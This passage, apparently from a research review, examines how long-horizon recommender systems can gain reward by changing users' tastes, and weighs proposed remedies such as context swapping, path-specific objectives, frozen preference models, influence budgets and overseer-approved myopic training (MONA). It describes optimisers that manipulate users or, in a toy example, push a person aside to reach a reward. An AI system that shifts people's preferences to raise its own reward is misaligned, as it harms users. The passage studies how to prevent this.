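| VK music retrieval | Which tracks to retrieve | Likes and listening | Rest of the session | Offline only |

A taste that lasts for weeks adds most to the reward of a system that credits a recommendation for what the user does on later visits. Among the launched recommenders in the table, YouTube's Learned Ranking Function and RLUR do this. Both still depend on models that predict immediate responses. RLUR only reweights these predictions, and YouTube's ranker uses them as its main inputs. The user–author system likewise adjusts a score from a conventional ranker.

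Published papers can't establish how common such systems are, because companies choose what to disclose. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most deployed rankers, including those at Meta and Pinterest, combined predictions with a hand-designed formula and tuned the formula by automated search. In 2026, Matveev and colleagues still described next-item prediction as the typical way to train the models that retrieve candidates. Rawat, in a chapter that excludes game engines, robotics and the post-training of language models, calls field applications of reinforcement learning rare and finds that few are adequately documented.

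The live results described here cover watching, visits, follows, purchases and satisfaction. None of them measures what users prefer, and all of them can rise while tastes stay the same. Even the satisfaction score in Kuaishou's search system is inferred from behaviour.

Before training a policy, Facebook's reinforcement-learning platform uses logs to fit a model that predicts the user's next state and reward. Engineers can use this model to check whether any feature of the state both responds to the system's actions and predicts reward. If none does, the problem reduces to a bandit, and a longer horizon has no benefit. This check is close to an empirical version of Everitt and colleagues' condition for an instrumental control incentive, which requires a path from the decision through some variable to the reward.

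A platform could run the same check on a feed, including its estimates of users' tastes among the features. A positive result would mean that recommendations shift those estimates in ways that matter for reward. It would not show that users' tastes had changed, because the estimates also shift when the system learns more about tastes users already had, as probably happened in Luo and colleagues' study of the bedtime campaign.

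## Can a platform optimise for the long term without rewarding preference change?

Platforms have good reasons to optimise for more than the next click. A myopic ranker can fill a feed with clickbait, because users click before they find the content disappointing. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what people like. Several proposals aim to reward a system for serving people well over time but not for changing their tastes.

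Suppose a service can show a user one of three videos. The table gives each video's expected clicks today and its effect on tomorrow's clicks, split by cause.

| Video | Clicks today | Change tomorrow from the user's likelihood of returning | Change tomorrow from the user's new taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Documentary | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial drama | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

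A myopic system shows the clickbait. A system that counts both days equally shows the serial, which scores 0.8 in total. A system that counted everything except the effect of new tastes would show the documentary, which scores 0.5 against 0.3 for the clickbait and 0.4 for the serial. Building this last system is hard because a click log doesn't record why tomorrow's clicks happen.

### Moving learners between users

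Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues tried on their unit tests, separates learners from the results of their own influence. N learners train in parallel in N copies of the environment, and each moves to the next copy after every step, so that learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. A learner that accepts a lower reward now to gain more later therefore passes the gain to another learner, and its own result is worse by comparison.

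In the unit tests, swapping brought undesirable behaviour down to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, in which learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. One possible reason is that each learner always hands its copy of the environment to the same neighbour. In a small population, frequent copying of learners may make that neighbour a duplicate, so that a cooperator's sacrifice benefits another cooperator. Swapping also kept the myopic Q-learners from ever cooperating more than half the time.

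In the news simulation, swapping had no clear effect on the speed or amount of drift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this simulation because the copies' user populations grow apart, so what works for one may not work for the next. Farquhar and colleagues add that learners eventually return to the copies they have influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

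A platform could do something similar by randomly reassigning users among the versions in an A/B test every day. If one version gave people a taste for serials, the next day's extra clicks would then be spread across all the versions, but the same would happen if it brought people back by showing them better videos. Swapping removes a version's credit for all its effects on the next day, so in the example it favours the clickbait. It can help keep a myopic system myopic when an outer loop selects among learners, but it doesn't provide a useful long horizon.

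### Crediting some effects and not others

Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which remove credit only for effects that pass through preferences. The designer first divides everything a recommendation can affect into two parts. The "delicate" part, Z, is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence, with users' preferences as the main example. The "robust" part, S, is everything else, such as how often a user visits.

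Let a be the recommendation under consideration, ā a default recommendation, and π the policy that the system expects to follow afterwards. The system chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, π, Z_ā)],

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the course that the user's preferences would have taken after the default. To evaluate the serial, the system works out all its other consequences but calculates tomorrow's clicks as if the user's tastes had developed without it. No choice of a can alter Z_ā, so the objective contains no path from the recommendation through preferences to reward, and the instrumental control incentive disappears.

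Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes them into the river to get past. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent has to evaluate the short path as though the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender designed this way could serve a taste for serials that a user had picked up from friends, but it would gain nothing by creating that taste.

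The designer has to decide what "default" means. A policy baseline simulates how preferences would develop under some trusted policy, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled option. If the platform can't simulate its users that well, it can use a state baseline, which is a rule for how preferences normally change, or assume that preferences stay fixed. The baseline must not depend, even indirectly, on the recommendation being considered, or the incentive to change preferences returns.

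No experiment can directly measure the path-specific effect more than one step ahead. Suppose a good documentary makes a user more likely to visit tomorrow. Clicks during the extra visit should count towards the objective. But the visit also exposes the user to more videos, which may change their taste, and any later clicks caused by that change should not count. Calculating the objective therefore requires knowing how the user would behave if they made the extra visit but their tastes developed as if the service had shown the default. An A/B test can't create that combination, but a simulator can, because the programmer can set visits and tastes separately. The accuracy of the result then depends on the simulator's assumptions about people.

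Farquhar and colleagues point out that even inaccurate estimates remove the incentive, because they still cut the path through Z. This holds only if Z contains the preferences that matter. For example, people who develop a taste for serials may also visit more often. If the platform's measure of loyalty reflects that change but its measure of taste doesn't, the system will still be rewarded for the new taste.

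### Less drift, but still some

In their version of the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust. With the fixed baseline, they scored recommenders as if users still had their original interests. They also tried a policy baseline, which assumed random recommendations, and a state baseline, which assumed that users came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

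All three reduced the final drift by similar amounts with little effect on accuracy, and the policy baseline was slightly ahead. They added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, which reduced drift. Later, moving between populations made the recommenders more accurate, and they eventually caused more drift.

This is good evidence that the method can remove an incentive that an outer loop introduced. It is weaker evidence about long-horizon recommenders, because the recommenders in the simulation were supervised predictors and the platform's long-term gains were not at stake.

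Since even random recommendations caused some drift, removing the incentive couldn't stop it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which requires that influence not aimed at the delicate state be unlikely to harm it. Their analogy is a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences from many directions. In the simulation, interests are unstable by design because every exposure raises them.

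A path-specific objective can do little when preferences are unstable. In the version of the A/B example where B leaves users jaded, the system treats the user's current taste as fixed at each decision. B is slightly more likely to get a click whichever item the user saw last, so the system keeps showing B, as a myopic system would, even though always showing A would bring more clicks in total.

An ordinary long-horizon system would keep showing A because it is rewarded for preserving the user's taste. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to preserve tastes as well as the incentive to change them.

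One harmful example is enough to show that preferences are unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove. In their example, the content that best fits a user's world-view also radicalises the user, so a recommender would show it even with no incentive to radicalise anyone.

### Judging by the user's original tastes

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This is a simple version of the fixed baseline, and it doesn't require a forecast of how tastes will change. The model has little time to become outdated within a single session, but it may over months. If a user of the A/B service comes to like B through friends, the frozen model still predicts click probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. The system therefore keeps showing A, which the user now clicks with probability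 0.3, even though they would click B with probability 0.8.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that the frozen standard can also make a system resist change. If Bob believed in conspiracy theories when the platform built its model of him and later stopped, the best policy under that model would be to get him to believe them again.

A frozen standard can even lead people away from the preferences it was based on. In an example that Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him, and he comes to hate the poet's life. By his original preferences, the assistant should keep encouraging him, however miserable he is.

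Regular retraining may not solve the problem, because Bob may tell the new model that he wants more conspiracy theories after the old one kept him interested in them. Retraining can also bring back the incentive to change users' tastes. If a system gets credit for rewards calculated by next month's model, it can gain by changing those tastes before the platform builds that model. The platform can prevent this by having the system evaluate the entire future with today's model, even though the platform plans to replace that model next month.

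### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting the shift in preferences itself, whether or not the system has an incentive to cause it. Let θₜ be a user's preferences at time t, π the recommender's policy and π₀ a reference policy. The gap between their effects is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where d is some measure of distance. The recommender must satisfy two conditions:

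Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

The paper describes B as a limit on total influence and δ as a limit on its speed, but the formulas don't quite match that description. Δ(t) is the distance between the two sets of preferences at time t, not how far they moved in that step. A lasting shift of 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 to the total at every step and uses up a budget of 5 after 50 steps. The same shift near the end of the period would use almost none of the budget. δ limits how far preferences can ever be from the reference, but a user's preferences could move that whole distance in one step. To limit speed, a platform would have to cap how much the distance changes from one step to the next.

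The formula also compares averages, so a policy that is equally likely to push a user to the far left or the far right could leave the average unchanged and use none of the budget.

With better formulas, a budget would count side effects, which path-specific objectives miss. But it leaves the incentive in place, because a long-horizon system would still get more reward by influencing users up to the limit. It would favour whichever shifts brought the most reward. The penalty in the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues is a softer form of the same idea, because it discourages shifts without forbidding them.

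*Constructive Alignment* reports no experiment and leaves the reference policy, the distance measure and the limits open. It suggests the reference might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. It acknowledges that minimal intervention is the wrong reference when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

Very strict limits could make a recommender useless. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider requiring users' preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing.

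### Changing tastes on purpose

Some researchers want recommenders to account for their own effects on users' preferences. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a service that never recommends harmful items, though users can find them elsewhere. Users either pick a recommended item or look for something independently, and their tastes shift towards whatever they pick. Three of the paper's six authors work at Meta.

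In this model, if tastes were fixed, adding a penalty for harm to the recommender's objective would provably change nothing, however large the penalty. The recommender could keep users away from harmful items only by getting them to click on its recommendations, which it already tries to do. A path-specific objective would have the same limitation in the model, because it treats tastes as following a course that the recommender can't affect. Removing credit for preference change would therefore also remove any reason for the recommender to lead people away from a taste for harmful material.

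Chee and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with tastes estimated from film ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence. For science fiction, the probability of a harmful choice was 5.4% with a recommender that assumed fixed tastes and 3.7% with one that accounted for changing tastes. The click rate was also higher with the second recommender, at 81% rather than 75%, because it favoured films that users would come to like more and that were unlike the harmful ones.

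This recommender is designed to change tastes, and it gets more clicks by doing so. The result depends on an assumed rule for how tastes change and on using a parental guide to define which tastes are bad. Most users would probably not accept any guide to political news in the same role.

*MONA* describes a way to include such judgements without training on long-term outcomes. The system remains myopic, but its immediate reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. In the original A/B example, showing the first B loses 0.1 expected clicks, so the system would show it only if the overseer valued the resulting change in taste at more than 0.1. The overseer therefore decides whether the new taste is welcome.

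No person could assess millions of items for every user, so a platform would need a model as the overseer. If it trained that model to predict later engagement, the predictions would be higher for users with a taste for B, because they click more. The model's approval would then reward the recommender for creating that taste, even with γ = 0.

Pinterest's extra reward for engagement outside a user's established interests partly resembles this approach, because engineers decided in advance which behaviour deserved more credit. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues report that the company has deployed the wider set of long-term rewards across several parts of its service. These rewards encourage new interests, so they are not an attempt to remove the incentive to change what users want.

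### Is staying myopic good enough?

The table compares the proposals with ordinary myopic training, using the three videos from the start of the section.

| Approach | Video it favours | What it needs to know about users | Who decides which preference changes are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | Clickbait | Their next response | Nobody |
| Context swapping | Clickbait | Their next response, in groups similar enough to swap | Nobody |
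| Frozen preference model | Documentary | Their original preferences | Users, through their past behaviour |
| Path-specific objective | Documentary | Their preferences now and how these would develop by default | The designer, by choosing the baseline and what counts as delicate |
| Influence budget | Serial if the budget allows, otherwise documentary | Their preferences under two policies | Whoever sets the reference and the limits |
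| Myopic training with approval | Depends on the overseer | Enough to forecast what is good for them | The overseer |

Myopic training has a large practical advantage, because it doesn't require the platform to measure preferences. It also limits what a system can learn to do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that if some form of influence takes several steps, a system trained over fewer steps can't carry it out during training. But a myopic system still favours the clickbait and can shift tastes by accident.

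A path-specific objective would keep most of the benefit of a long horizon if people come back mainly because the videos are good. If they come back mainly because the service has changed their tastes, the platform would lose nearly as much of that benefit as it would with myopic training, and would have to do far more work. The published live tests of long-horizon systems don't show which is true, because they don't measure preferences.

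No platform appears to have reported using context swapping, a path-specific objective, a frozen preference model or an influence budget to protect users' tastes. The papers proposing these methods contain simulations or theory, and Chee and colleagues report no deployment at Meta. Companies disclose little about their training objectives, so some may use similar methods privately. Those companies would still need a way to distinguish changes in what a user likes from changes in what the user clicks on.
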